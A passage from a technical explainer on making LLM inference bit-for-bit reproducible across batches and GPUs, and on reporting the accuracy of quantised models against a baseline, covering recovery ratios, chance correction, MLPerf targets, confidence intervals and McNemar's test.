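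The third rule matters even on one GPU. When the researchers let cores add their subtotals in whatever order they finished, 50 runs gave 50 different results for five of six matrix shapes. With a fixed order, all 50 runs gave the same result, and the kernel was slightly faster.

ReproFuse also reads the weights in BF16 and converts them inside the kernel, which avoids LayerCast's large FP32 copies. It ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S.

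With the linear layers matching bit for bit, all three GPUs generated identical tokens in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the output for one GSM8K question differed by a single token at an exact tie, but the final answer was the same. The researchers traced this difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. For the same reason, only 9.6% of the logit gaps matched exactly between the H100 and another GPU, so identical text still depends partly on the remaining differences being small.

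ReproFuse has been tested only on single NVIDIA GPUs. For models split over several GPUs, Zhao and colleagues describe *tree-based invariant kernels*, which arrange each sum as the same binary tree regardless of the number of GPUs.

In the earlier example, the four quarters have sums of 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003. The tree always adds the first two quarters, then the last two, and then the two subtotals. In BF16, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, 0.003 + 0.003 gives about 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds to 1.0078125. The result is the same whether four GPUs each hold one quarter or two GPUs each calculate one subtotal, provided the rounding happens at the same points in the tree.

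### Fixed batch shapes

A request's position in a batch of fixed shape rarely affects its output, so an engine can keep its fast ordinary kernels and control the batch shape instead.

BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, has a version called Rows that puts each prompt in a row of fixed width, usually a multiple of 64 tokens. A 150-token prompt would get a 192-token row. In a batch of four, the kernels would then always receive four 192-token rows, whatever the other three prompts contain. This took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary padding in PyTorch and 5.4% to 6.9% longer than the default mode in vLLM.

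The overhead grows when prompts of very different lengths share a width. On one group of code-editing requests, Rows took 43.5% longer than ordinary padding. BlockLock also fixes the batch size, so an evaluator would need to fill the last, incomplete batch of a benchmark with dummy questions.

A second version, Pack, joins the prompts end to end and always places the protected prompt last. Only that prompt continues to decoding, so Pack suits an audit of a single answer better than a full benchmark.

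CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, runs each prompt's prefill alone, then pads every decode step to the same number of requests, 256 in their tests. If only ten replies are still running, the other 246 places hold padding. CoRun also stops the attention kernel from splitting its sums during decode, because those splits can depend on the other requests.

With many requests at once, CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but with only one active request, it became slower once the padding exceeded 64 places. Qi and colleagues tested their own version of CoRun under the conditions that suit it least, with just four requests, and it took more than three times as long as Rows.

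### Checking tokens and repairing them

LLM-42 lets the engine generate tokens the fast way and then checks them. *LLM-42* describes a cycle of three steps:

1. *Decode.* The engine generates a block of tokens, often 32 or 64, in ordinary batches of any size.
2. *Verify.* It processes the block again in one pass of fixed shape, which always adds in the same order.
3. *Roll back.* At the first mismatch, it takes the verified token, discards the rest of the block and continues from there.

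Suppose the engine generates three tokens and the check matches the first but not the second. The engine keeps the first token, replaces the second and generates the third again. It also replaces the block's KV cache entries with those from the check, because small differences in them could affect later tokens.

Longer blocks make checking more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch. The engine recomputed 6.8% of tokens with 32-token blocks and 46.4% with 256-token blocks. LLM-42 therefore checks short blocks from several requests together.

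LLM-42 works best when few requests need repeatable answers, since the others can skip the check. In the test with 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode.

Evidence conflicts on how fast it is when every request needs checking, as in a benchmark. *LLM-42* found it faster than SGLang's mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In their tests, the check rejected 18% of tokens for Qwen3-8B and 45% for a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, which makes a mismatch more likely.

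MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, checks only the steps where the margin between the top two logits is small. To make all the test outputs match the reference for Llama 3.1 8B, it had to check every step with a margin below 4.0, which was 18.56% of decode steps. Only 0.48% of steps flipped on that benchmark, so it made about 39 checks for each flip.

On an A6000 with batches of eight, MarginGate added 29.0% to Llama's latency, while LLM-42 added 64.6%. For a reasoning model with more near-ties, MarginGate had to check 49.5% of steps and added 84.5% to latency, compared with 72.0% for LLM-42. The MarginGate prototype restarts generation after each repair, but a version built into the engine could avoid these restarts.

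MarginGate's threshold comes from tests, so it does not guarantee a match on new questions. The published percentages are consistent with 120 test outputs per model. If so, a threshold that produced no mismatches in the tests could still miss mismatches in up to about 2.5% of new outputs. MarginGate also does not change the KV cache when the token agrees, so it makes the text repeatable but not the logits.

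### Scope and cost compared

The three A6000 figures in this table come from the same tests, so they can be compared with each other. The other figures come from different hardware, models and baselines.

| Remedy | Protects against changes in | Result can still change with | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant modes | batch size and companions, on some models | GPU model, GPU count, software version | 24–36% less throughput (SGLang, H100) |
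| Vosti | batch, chunk size, cache reuse | GPU model, software version | 1.36–3.19 times the decode speed of vLLM's batch-invariant mode (H200) |
| Full FP32 | none exactly, but flips are rare | any change in order | about twice the time and memory of BF16 |
| LayerCast | none exactly, but flips are rare | any change in order | 133–374% more latency than BF16 (A6000) |
| ReproFuse | GPU model and batch size up to 64, for linear layers | attention kernel | 1.17–3.1 times the speed of LayerCast (A100, H100, L40S) |
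| Tree-based kernels | number of GPUs | GPU model | not included in these tests |
| BlockLock-Rows | companions | batch size, row width, GPU model | 5.4–6.9% more latency than default vLLM (batches of four) |
| CoRun | companions, order of arrival | GPU model, GPU count, software version | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| LLM-42 | batch size and companions | GPU model, software version | 48–72% more latency than BF16 (A6000) |
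| MarginGate | batch size and companions, for text only | flips above the threshold | 9–85% more latency than BF16 (A6000) |

A batch-invariant mode is the simplest choice for a benchmark that always runs on one server, if the mode works with the model. For runs on different types of GPU, only ReproFuse fixes the order of addition across them, while FP32 and LayerCast make disagreements rare but don't eliminate them.

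### A short check for evaluators

An evaluator can test a setup before relying on it, using a simplified version of the tests by Qin and colleagues. About 20 questions of different lengths are enough to find common problems. Some should be longer than one prefill chunk and, for models like Gemma, longer than the attention window. The evaluator saves the logits at every step and makes four comparisons:

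1. *Alone.* Run each question by itself, restart the engine and run it again. A mismatch points to autotuning or to a kernel that is not repeatable.
2. *In a batch.* Run the same questions together, at the batch size planned for the benchmark and at one other size.
3. *In another order.* Shuffle the questions and run them again.
4. *With a warm cache.* First send a request that begins with the same text, then the question itself. Check the engine's count of cache hits to make sure that it reused the stored text.

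The logits should match those from the first run bit for bit, up to the first token that differs. If only the last comparison fails, turning off prefix caching may be enough.

Comparing only the text would miss many problems. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun on each model with 32 prompts and up to 8 tokens per reply, for a maximum of 256 tokens. If an ordinary engine flips 0.3% of tokens, it has a 46% chance (0.997²⁵⁶) of producing 256 tokens without a flip. The CoRun test was stricter than a text comparison because it also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly.

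The check is worth repeating after every software update, since a new kernel can bring the problem back. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined published GPU kernels written by AI agents. Of the 83 for which batching was relevant, 19 gave results that depended on the batch. Ordinary correctness tests can miss this because they allow small numerical differences.

### A repeatable score may not be typical

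A deterministic engine adds numbers in the same order every time, but that order is only one of many it could use. Cooper and colleagues split the same sums into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and got five different results for every matrix shape they tried. All five are valid roundings of the same exact sum.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, one reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 contest problems on A100s. With a deterministic engine, it might solve 11 every time or 16 every time, and repeating the run would not reveal whether that score was unusually low or high.

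Repeatable inference can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zero for every logit would satisfy their definition. A duplicated start token or an unwanted repetition penalty would lower the score by the same amount in every run.

The same problem affects comparisons between quantised models. Suppose two 4-bit versions of a model solve the same 700 of 1,000 questions, and near-ties decide another 20. In one deterministic setup, version A gets 13 of those 20 right and version B gets 7, so A leads by 71.3% to 70.7% on every rerun. With another equally valid order of addition, A might get 8 and B 12, and B would lead. Equal scores would be just as inconclusive, because luck on the near-ties could hide a real difference in quality.

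## Scores reported relative to a baseline

If a 4-bit model scores 76%, quantisation may have made it worse, or the original may have scored 76% too. To find out, evaluators compare the variant with a *reference run*, a run of the original model in a stated configuration. The same loss can look trivial or severe depending on how they express the comparison.

### Four ways to state a loss

Let *r* be the reference accuracy, *v* the variant's accuracy and *c* the accuracy expected from guessing. Each of these measures answers a different question:

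- *Absolute difference*, *v* − *r*: how many more or fewer questions in every hundred does the variant get right?
- *Recovery*, *v*/*r*: what share of the reference accuracy does the variant keep?
- *Relative change in errors*, (1 − *v*)/(1 − *r*) − 1: how much more often does the variant give a wrong answer?
- *Chance-corrected recovery*, (*v* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*): what share of the reference run's lead over guessing does the variant keep?

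The table applies them to three invented results on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%.

| Reference and variant | Difference | Recovery | Change in errors | Chance-corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 76% | −4 points | 95.0% | +20% | 92.7% |
| 30% and 28% | −2 points | 93.3% | +3% | 60.0% |
| 98% and 96% | −2 points | 98.0% | +100% | 97.3% |

A fall from 98% to 96% looks mild when reported as about 98% recovery, but it doubles the number of wrong answers, which matters to anyone who uses the answers without checking them. A fall from 30% to 28% hardly changes the number of errors, but if guessing would score 25%, it removes 40% of the model's lead over guessing.

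On GSM8K, Kurtić and colleagues measured 96.0% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in BF16 and 95.5% in INT8. The INT8 model recovered 99.5% of the BF16 score, but its error rate rose by about an eighth, from 4.0% to 4.5%. The difference is about seven questions, so it may be noise.

Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse. *Efficient LLM Inference on CPUs* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its 4-bit models stay within a 1% relative loss of FP32. One of the models averages 0.689 in FP32 and 0.680 in one of its two INT4 versions. That loss is less than one percentage point (0.9), but it is 1.3% of the FP32 score, which exceeds the reported 1% limit.

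Recovery measures how much of the baseline's accuracy a variant kept. On the standard benchmarks in Kurtić and colleagues' study, the INT8 version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a recovery of 100.3% and the INT8 version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama had 99.3%, even though the larger model scored about 12 points higher. Recovery helps someone decide whether to quantise a model they have already chosen, but choosing between models requires the actual scores.

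### Correcting for guesses

Chance correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 80% into 73.3%, and 76% into 68.0%. The second corrected score is 92.7% of the first, as shown in the table. The relative change in errors is the same with or without the correction, because 1 − *k* equals (1 − *a*)/(1 − *c*) and the factor 1 − *c* cancels.

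Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, shows *k* on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of raw accuracy. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives an example in which 60% accuracy on GPQA, a four-option science test, becomes 46.67. If the parts of a test have different numbers of options, the leaderboard corrects each part's score before averaging. For tasks where the model writes out its answer, such as competition mathematics, it sets the chance level to zero, so the correction changes nothing.

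Correcting for the baseline can reverse a ranking. In an example from Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A's raw average is higher, 26 to 25. The leaderboard's formula changes A's 52 to 4 and B's 40 to 0, so the corrected averages are 2 for A and 5 for B.

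The leaderboard sets every score below chance to zero, so B's 40 becomes 0 instead of −20. This distorts recovery calculations because it removes unlucky results but keeps lucky ones. Recovery also can't be calculated when the reference score is zero, since it would require dividing by zero.

The chance level can also be wrong. recojt pointed out in *Normalization for MuSR object placement* that the questions in one part of the reasoning test MuSR have between two and five options. The leaderboard team replied that it assumes five for every question, which gives a chance level of 20%. If half the questions had two options and half had five, guessing would score 35%. An accuracy of 40% would then rescale to 7.7 points instead of 25.

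Correcting for guessing also magnifies noise when the reference model barely beats chance. Kurtić and colleagues used the leaderboard's scale for their harder benchmarks. On GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 3.7 in BF16 and 5.7 in FP8, a recovery of 156%. In raw accuracy, the scores are 27.8% and 29.3%, only 1.5 points apart.

To avoid such figures, they based their per-task conclusions on benchmarks where the BF16 model scored above 40. On those benchmarks, the lowest recovery for INT4 was 98%. But the rule also excludes the small model's result on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test with about 12,000 questions, where INT4 recovered only 93.6%. This loss is probably real, because the BF16 model got about 38% of the questions right and guessing would get 10%. A cut-off based on the lead over guessing and the number of questions would have included this result.

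### Averaging over several benchmarks

Suppose a quantised model falls from 80% to 76% on one benchmark and rises from 10% to 12% on another. Its recoveries, meaning its scores as percentages of the original model's, are 95% and 120%, which average 107.5%. If an evaluator averages the scores first, the original has 45% and the quantised model 44%, so recovery is 97.8%. Whether the quantised model appears better or worse than the original therefore depends on whether the evaluator divides or averages first.

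A mean of ratios weights both recoveries equally, so a gain of 2 points on the low-scoring test outweighs a loss of 4 on the other. A ratio of means weights each recovery in proportion to its reference score, here 8/9 for the high-scoring test and 1/9 for the low-scoring one.

Kurtić and colleagues used the ratio of means and report 101.2% for the small Llama in FP8 on the six harder benchmarks. The mean of the six separate recoveries would be 109.9%, mostly because recovery on GPQA was 156%. The median, which the Nemotron developers used for their 4-bit models, would be 100.2%.

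A median limits the effect of one absurd ratio, but it would also hide a severe loss on one benchmark. Other averages can hide such a loss too. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests, the smallest reasoning model had an overall recovery of 93.5% in INT4, but its recovery was 97% on MATH500, 94% on GPQA Diamond and only 82% on AIME. A table of recoveries should therefore show every benchmark, along with the reference scores.

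### Choosing the reference run

Everything that differs between the two runs affects the recovery figure. To measure quantisation alone, the reference run should use the checkpoint (the exact weights) from which the variant was made, with the same questions, prompt, scoring rule, engine version, decoding settings and length limit as the variant's run. Preferably, the hardware and batch size should also match.

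Both runs also need the same answer key. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes an index that compares hosting companies. Version 1.1 corrected the key for two questions in a 25-question test of long documents. Each question is worth 4 points, so identical answers could score up to 8 points differently under the two keys, which would distort a new score divided by an old reference score.

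A *control run* repeats the reference run with only a change that should not matter, and shows how far recovery can differ from 100% from such a change alone. The three repeated GSM8K scores given earlier ranged from 62.3% to 63.7%. Dividing the lowest by the highest gives a recovery of 97.8%, even though the model was not quantised.

### Published scores as denominators

Dividing by a published score avoids running the original model, which takes time and may need a larger GPU, but the published score may come from a different setup. Hugging Face started its leaderboard after its researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce such scores. The scores came without code, and many developers had chosen the prompt or setup that suited their model best.

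A difference in software alone can invalidate the comparison. If someone ran a quantised copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Ollama and divided its GSM8K score by the original's score in transformers, the Ollama defaults described earlier would reduce recovery to about 79% even if quantisation itself did not lower the score.

The published number may also be on another scale. chenxiaobooo, in *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?*, asked whether the evaluation program's output already includes the leaderboard's correction. The leaderboard team replied that it normalises scores only for display. Suppose the original model's raw GPQA accuracy is 60%, which the leaderboard shows as 46.67, and a user measures 57% for a 4-bit version. These are the possible results:

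- *Raw score divided by leaderboard score*: 57/46.67 = 122%.
- *Raw score divided by raw score*: 57/60 = 95%.
- *Both scores corrected for chance*: 42.67/46.67 = 91.4%.

The first figure is meaningless, but a reader can spot the mistake only from the figure's size. On a benchmark with a lower chance level, the same mistake could produce a plausible figure.

Published scores can also become outdated when the evaluation program or the tests change. Hugging Face fixed the version of the evaluation program for its first leaderboard, and people using later versions got different results. That leaderboard's GSM8K setup also treated a colon as the end of a reply, which cut off wordy models. Some of these models scored 0 on GSM8K but did well on the harder mathematics tests that the leaderboard later adopted.

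### Separating the machine from the quantisation

Suppose an evaluator has a BF16 score from machine A and an INT4 score from machine B. A reference run on each machine can separate the effect of changing machines from the effect of changing precision.

| Machine | BF16 | INT4 | Recovery on that machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 77.6% | 97.0% |
| B | 78.0% | 75.7% | 97.1% |

Dividing B's INT4 score by A's BF16 score gives 94.6%, which overstates the damage done by quantisation. With letters for the machines, the figure splits into two factors:

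*v*ᴮ/*r*ᴬ = (*r*ᴮ/*r*ᴬ) × (*v*ᴮ/*r*ᴮ)

The first factor is the effect of the machine on the original model, 78.0/80.0 = 97.5%. The second is the effect of quantisation on machine B, 97.1%. Their product is 94.6%.

This separation gives a single quantisation effect only if quantisation lowers the score by about the same amount on both machines. If it doesn't, the two factors *interact*. Suppose machine A has no FP4 circuits and its engine leaves the activations in 16 bits, while machine B computes with 4-bit activations. The original model might score 80.0% on both, and the 4-bit version 79.2% on A and 76.8% on B. Recovery is then 99% on A and 96% on B. The evaluator has to report both figures, because their average would describe neither machine. Each figure contains noise, so a small gap between the two recoveries is not evidence of an interaction.

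An interaction can exist under one measure and not under another. If scores fall from 80% to 76% on one machine and from 40% to 38% on another, recovery is 95% on both, but the losses are 4 points and 2 points.

Sometimes the original model doesn't fit on the second machine. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes in BF16 and about 35 in 4 bits, so a 48-gigabyte GPU can hold only the quantised version. The evaluator can then run the quantised version on both machines. Its recovery on A measures the effect of quantisation there, and the ratio of its two scores measures the effect of the machine on the quantised model. Detecting an interaction between the two effects would require a fourth run, of the original model on B, as in a crossed design.

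### Accuracy targets in MLPerf

MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests for AI hardware run by the consortium MLCommons, uses recovery as an entry condition. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, companies in the "closed" division must use the same model as the reference implementation. They may still quantise it, provided that it stays accurate enough. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the targets for version 6.1, including these:

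| Model | Reference format | Reference score | Required share | Lowest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | FP16 | 81.91% | 99% | 81.09% |
| gpt-oss-120b | not listed | 83.13% | 99% | 82.30% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | BF16 | 0.7903 | 99% | 0.7824 |
| Llama 2 70B | FP32 | 44.43 | 99.9% | 44.39 |

The first two scores are accuracies. Qwen3-VL is scored on sorting products into categories, with partial credit for near misses. The Llama score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The baseline number format differs between models, so "99%" means 99% of the FP16 score in one row and of the BF16 score in another.

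When the reference score is high, a 99% target allows a large relative increase in errors. The suite's speech-recognition model, Whisper, has a word error rate of 2.07% in FP32, so it gets 97.93% of words right. If the target applies to the share of correct words, as it did for an older speech test in the suite, the minimum passing score is 99% of 97.93%, or 96.95%. The error rate could then rise to 3.05%, a relative increase of 47%. The suite also has a stricter 99.9% target for Whisper, which would allow an increase of about 5%.

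To limit noise in its reference scores, MLCommons averaged ten runs of Qwen3-VL. For gpt-oss, MLCommons (2026) requires eight answers to each question on a mathematics contest, five on GPQA Diamond and three on programming problems.

Speed and accuracy tests for gpt-oss use different questions, so a company could run an accurate configuration for the accuracy test and a faster, less accurate one for the speed test. Version 6.0 therefore added two checks. One measures GPQA accuracy while the system runs in speed mode. The other requires the average reply in the speed test to be within 10% of the reference length, since a system could also save time by giving shorter replies.

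Each target is a fixed number that companies do not remeasure on their own hardware. A pass therefore covers the combined effect of the machine, the software and quantisation, which is what a buyer needs to know, but it can't show how much each one reduced accuracy. Companies also gain nothing from accuracy above the target, so two systems that pass may differ by almost 1% of the reference score, or by more if one scores above the reference.

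### An index of hosting companies

Artificial Analysis publishes recovery figures for companies that host open models. It runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference, and lists the GPU, engine version, number format and launch options for each model. The reference for GLM-5.3 uses FP8, while the one for gpt-oss-120b uses MXFP4 for the experts and BF16 for attention. A score of 100% therefore means that a host matches the developer's recommended setup, not a 16-bit model.

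The index is the average of three ratios of a host's score to the reference score, one each for tool use, hard reasoning and long documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-use test, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be 86%.

That figure would not measure the effect of quantisation, because the low tool-use scores came from the way hosts parse and format tool calls. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored at most half the reference score on hard reasoning. The lowest-scoring hosts of both models wrote roughly half as many tokens as the reference. Recovery can show that a service lost accuracy, but finding the cause requires the diagnosis described earlier.

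### The uncertainty of a ratio

Recovery inherits noise from both scores. If *R* = *v*/*r*, its variance is approximately

Var(*R*) ≈ *R*² × [Var(*v*)/*v*² + Var(*r*)/*r*² − 2 Cov(*v*, *r*)/(*v* × *r*)]

The last term contains the *covariance*, which is positive when the two runs tend to get the same questions right. This covariance usually makes recovery much more certain than you would expect from the uncertainty in each score alone, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores.

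Suppose both runs answer the same 1,000 questions. The reference gets 800 right and the variant 760, and 740 of those are the same questions. The steps are:

1. The variance of a single accuracy *a* is *a*(1 − *a*)/1,000, which gives 0.000182 for the variant and 0.000160 for the reference.
2. The covariance is (0.740 − 0.760 × 0.800)/1,000, or 0.000132.
3. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000316, 0.000250 and −0.000434, which sum to 0.000132.
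4. Multiplying by 0.95² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0109, or 1.1 percentage points.

The 95% interval for recovery is therefore about 92.9% to 97.1%. Without the covariance term, it would be 90.6% to 99.4%, about twice as wide. Published tables rarely show how many questions both runs got right, so readers usually can't calculate the narrower interval.

For chance-corrected recovery, *v* − *c* and *r* − *c* replace *v* and *r* in the denominators, and the corrected ratio replaces *R*. The variances and covariance stay the same. With four options, the corrected recovery in this example is 92.7%, with a standard error of 1.6 points.

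A *bootstrap* over questions avoids the formula and also works for averages over several benchmarks:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, and keep each question's two marks together.
2. Calculate both accuracies and their ratio for this sample.
3. Repeat the process 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

Keeping the marks together preserves the covariance. If the model answered each question several times, all its answers to a question must stay together too. With several benchmarks, the evaluator draws questions separately from each one.

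Artificial Analysis calculates its intervals from the variation between repeated runs of the same questions, and includes the uncertainty in both the reference run's score and the host's. Such an interval shows whether a host would probably fall short again on the same test. The bootstrap also covers the chance that another set of similar questions would have given a different result. NIST, the US standards agency, also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from "generalized accuracy", and gets wider intervals for the second because they account for the selection of questions.

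In Kurtić and colleagues' study, the smallest reasoning model scored 30.1% on AIME in BF16 and 24.6% in INT4, with spreads of 5.3 and 5.1 points over 20 answers per problem. If these spreads are standard deviations between runs, each average has a standard error of just over 1 point. The two sets of answers were drawn separately at random, so the covariance term is about zero for a fixed set of problems. Recovery is then 82%, with an interval of roughly 72% to 92%. The score clearly fell in INT4, but noise between repeats leaves the size of the loss uncertain, at roughly 8% to 28% of the BF16 score.

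Random error in a reference run shifts the recovery of every variant compared with it in the same direction. If the reference scores 78% when its long-run average is 80%, every variant's recovery comes out about 2.6% too high. When most variants in a table exceed 100% recovery, the reference run may have scored low by chance. Averaging several reference runs, as MLCommons did, reduces this error.

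The variance formula becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the four-option test in the example of 30% and 28% had 1,000 questions. The 95% interval for the reference accuracy would run from 27.2% to 32.8%, so its lead over guessing could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points. A chance-corrected recovery of 60% then has little meaning, and it is better to report the absolute difference of 2 points with its own interval.

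## Paired tests on individual questions

Two runs can have the same accuracies as another pair and yet disagree on far more questions. Counting the disagreements requires each run's mark on every question. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the reference run got 800 right and the variant 760, and 740 of those were the same questions. The marks fill a two-by-two table:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
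|---|---|---|
| **Variant right** | *d* = 740 | *c* = 20 |
| **Variant wrong** | *b* = 60 | *a* = 180 |

Here *b* counts the questions that only the reference run got right, and *c* those that only the variant got right. Each of these 80 questions is a *correctness flip*. With *N* questions in total:

- *Flip rate*: (*b* + *c*)/*N* = 80/1,000 = 8%.
- *Accuracy drop*: (*b* − *c*)/*N* = 40/1,000 = 4 points. A negative drop is a gain.

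A reader can calculate both counts from *N*, the flip rate and the drop, using *b* = *N* × (flip rate + drop) / 2 and *c* = *N* × (flip rate − drop) / 2.

### McNemar's test

The variant in this example may not really be worse, since another 1,000 questions of the same kind might have favoured it. In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for matched data of this sort that uses only *b* and *c*. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it to check whether a faster or smaller version of a language model has lost accuracy. The exact one-sided test follows in four steps:

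1. Let *P*ᵦ be the probability that only the reference run gets a random question right, and *P*꜀ the probability that only the variant does. The true drop is *P*ᵦ − *P*꜀.
2. If there is no true drop, the two probabilities are equal, so a question that flips is equally likely to flip in either direction.
3. Given *n* = *b* + *c* flips, *b* then behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin.
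4. The p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads, [C(*n*, *b*) + C(*n*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)]/2ⁿ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* flips.

With 12 flips, 9 of them losses, the p-value is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 7.3%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. With the 60 losses and 20 gains in the table, the p-value is about 1 in 230,000.

Questions that both runs got right or both got wrong don't enter the calculation, but the p-value does depend on the number of flips. If the same 4-point drop had come from 220 losses and 180 gains, the p-value would be about 2.6%, which is the chance of getting at least 40 more heads than tails in 400 coin tosses.

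The exact test is conservative when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With 9 losses in 12 flips, the mid-p value is 189/4,096, or 4.6%, while the exact test's p-value is above 5%. Because the two versions can fall on different sides of the 5% threshold, an evaluator should choose one before looking at the counts.

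The standard error of the drop also comes from the flips. Give each question a value *D* of 1 if only the reference run got it right, −1 if only the variant did, and 0 otherwise. The average of *D* is *P*ᵦ − *P*꜀ and the average of *D*² is *P*ᵦ + *P*꜀, so

Var(*D*) = *P*ᵦ + *P*꜀ − (*P*ᵦ − *P*꜀)²

If there is no true drop, the last term is zero and the variance equals the flip rate. The standard error of the average over *N* independent questions is then √(flip rate/*N*), or 0.9 points for 1,000 questions and an 8% flip rate.

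### Four control runs

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tested the method on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They used the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which contain 25,282 questions. The reference run used BF16 in vLLM, split over eight H100 GPUs, and scored 42.43%. Four control runs used the same model:

| Control run | *b* | *c* | Drop (points) | Flip rate | p-value |
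|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 1.31% | 0.63 |
| transformers instead of vLLM | about 339 | about 359 | −0.08 | 2.76% | 0.79 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | −0.01 | 2.40% | 0.56 |
| A100 instead of H100 | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 2.73% | 0.92 |

Hundreds of marks changed in every run, but no run's score dropped significantly. All four runs scored slightly higher than the reference, which may have scored a little low by chance.

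The study reports the transformers result as a drop of 0.079 points, which appears to be a sign error because accuracy rose from 42.43% to 42.51%. It doesn't give *b* and *c* for this run, so the counts in the table are calculated from its flip rate and the corrected accuracy change. These counts reproduce the published p-value of 0.79, whereas a drop of the same size would give about 0.24.

In the repeated run, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out its working. The other three were on IFEval, a test of following instructions that also uses generated text. There were none on the four multiple-choice benchmarks, which the evaluation program scores by likelihood. Running on one GPU, however, changed 0.5% to 1.3% of the marks on those four benchmarks, compared with almost 7% on MATH and IFEval.

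A bug in vLLM forced the researchers to run MATH on a single A100. The A100 comparison on that benchmark therefore changes the number of GPUs as well as their type, and can't separate the two effects.

### Quantised variants

The researchers then compared quantised versions of three models with their BF16 originals:

| Model | Variant | *b* | *c* | Drop (points) | Flip rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
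| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 12.63% | <0.0001 |
| | FP8 KV cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 9.03% | <0.0001 |
| | FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 8.71% | 0.60 |
| | FP8, dynamic scales | 964 | 952 | 0.05 | 7.58% | 0.40 |
| | INT8 (W8A8) | 946 | 941 | 0.02 | 7.46% | 0.46 |
| | 8-bit weights (W8A16) | 577 | 549 | 0.11 | 4.45% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 9,383 | 1,380 | 39.46 | 53.07% | <0.0001 |
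| | INT8 (W8A8) | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 4.18% | <0.0001 |
| | FP8 KV cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 4.18% | 0.025 |
| | FP8, dynamic scales | 346 | 306 | 0.20 | 3.21% | 0.063 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.87 | 10.64% | <0.0001 |
| | FP8, dynamic scales | 875 | 853 | 0.09 | 6.83% | 0.31 |

The 70B rows cover 20,282 questions. They leave out MATH, where a parsing problem pushed even the BF16 model's score close to zero.

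The 70B model's 39-point drop in 4 bits was probably not caused by quantisation. The researchers attribute it to a bug in vLLM, because the same file lost much less accuracy in a spot check with transformers. McNemar's test can show that a run was worse than its reference, but not why, so a significant result still has to be diagnosed as described earlier.

The other 4-bit models lost 1.73 and 0.87 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain either loss. With INT8, the 8B model lost almost nothing, while the 70B model lost 0.61 points, in line with the INT8 losses that Kurtić and colleagues found for larger models on harder tests.

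### The 8-bit KV cache in detail

Llama 3.1 8B with an FP8 KV cache is a useful case because its score drops so little that the change could easily be dismissed. This setting also makes vLLM calculate attention in FP8. The full counts are *a* = 13,512, *b* = 1,241, *c* = 1,042 and *d* = 9,487.

1. The number of flips is 1,241 + 1,042 = 2,283, or 9.03% of the questions.
2. The drop is 1,241 − 1,042 = 199 questions, or 0.79 points.
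3. With no true drop, *b* would average 2,283/2 = 1,141.5, with a standard deviation of √2,283/2 = 23.9.
4. The observed *b* is 99.5 higher, or 4.2 standard deviations. The exact p-value is 0.000017, about 1 in 59,000.

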